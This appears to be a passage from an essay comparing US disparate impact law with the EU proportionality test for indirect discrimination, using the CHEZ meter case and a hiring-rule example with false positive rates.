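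The Supreme Court may soon further narrow disparate impact law. Law360's *Justices Poised To Scrutinize Bias Test Disfavored By Trump* reports that the Court will review the role of disparate impact evidence in a school admissions case, and that its ruling could affect employment law.

### The European proportionality test

The EU equivalent of disparate impact is indirect discrimination. A neutral rule that puts one group at a particular disadvantage is lawful only if it pursues a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. Courts may also ask whether the harm is out of proportion to the aim, even when no milder measure would work.

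In *CHEZ* (2015), an electricity company had installed meters six to seven metres above the ground in a mostly Roma district of the Bulgarian town of Dupnitsa, too high for residents to read easily. Elsewhere it placed them at about 1.7 metres. The company said the high meters were needed because tampering was widespread in the district. The EU's Court of Justice held that the company had to prove this and could not just call it common knowledge. Even if the high meters were the only way to prevent tampering, the national court had to weigh that aim against the inconvenience and stigma for residents who had done nothing wrong.

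Weighing the harm can change the result when a tool is only slightly useful. Suppose the groups at 51% and 49% risk are now two groups of 1,000 job applicants who might quit, and an employer rejects everyone above 50%. This rule makes 980 mistakes, while tossing a coin for each applicant would make about 1,000 and remove the gap in false positive rates. Under the Office of Legal Counsel's approach, the employer could probably keep its rule, because the rule is helpful and the coin is not equally effective. A European court could ask whether avoiding 20 mistakes among 2,000 people is worth rejecting an entire group.
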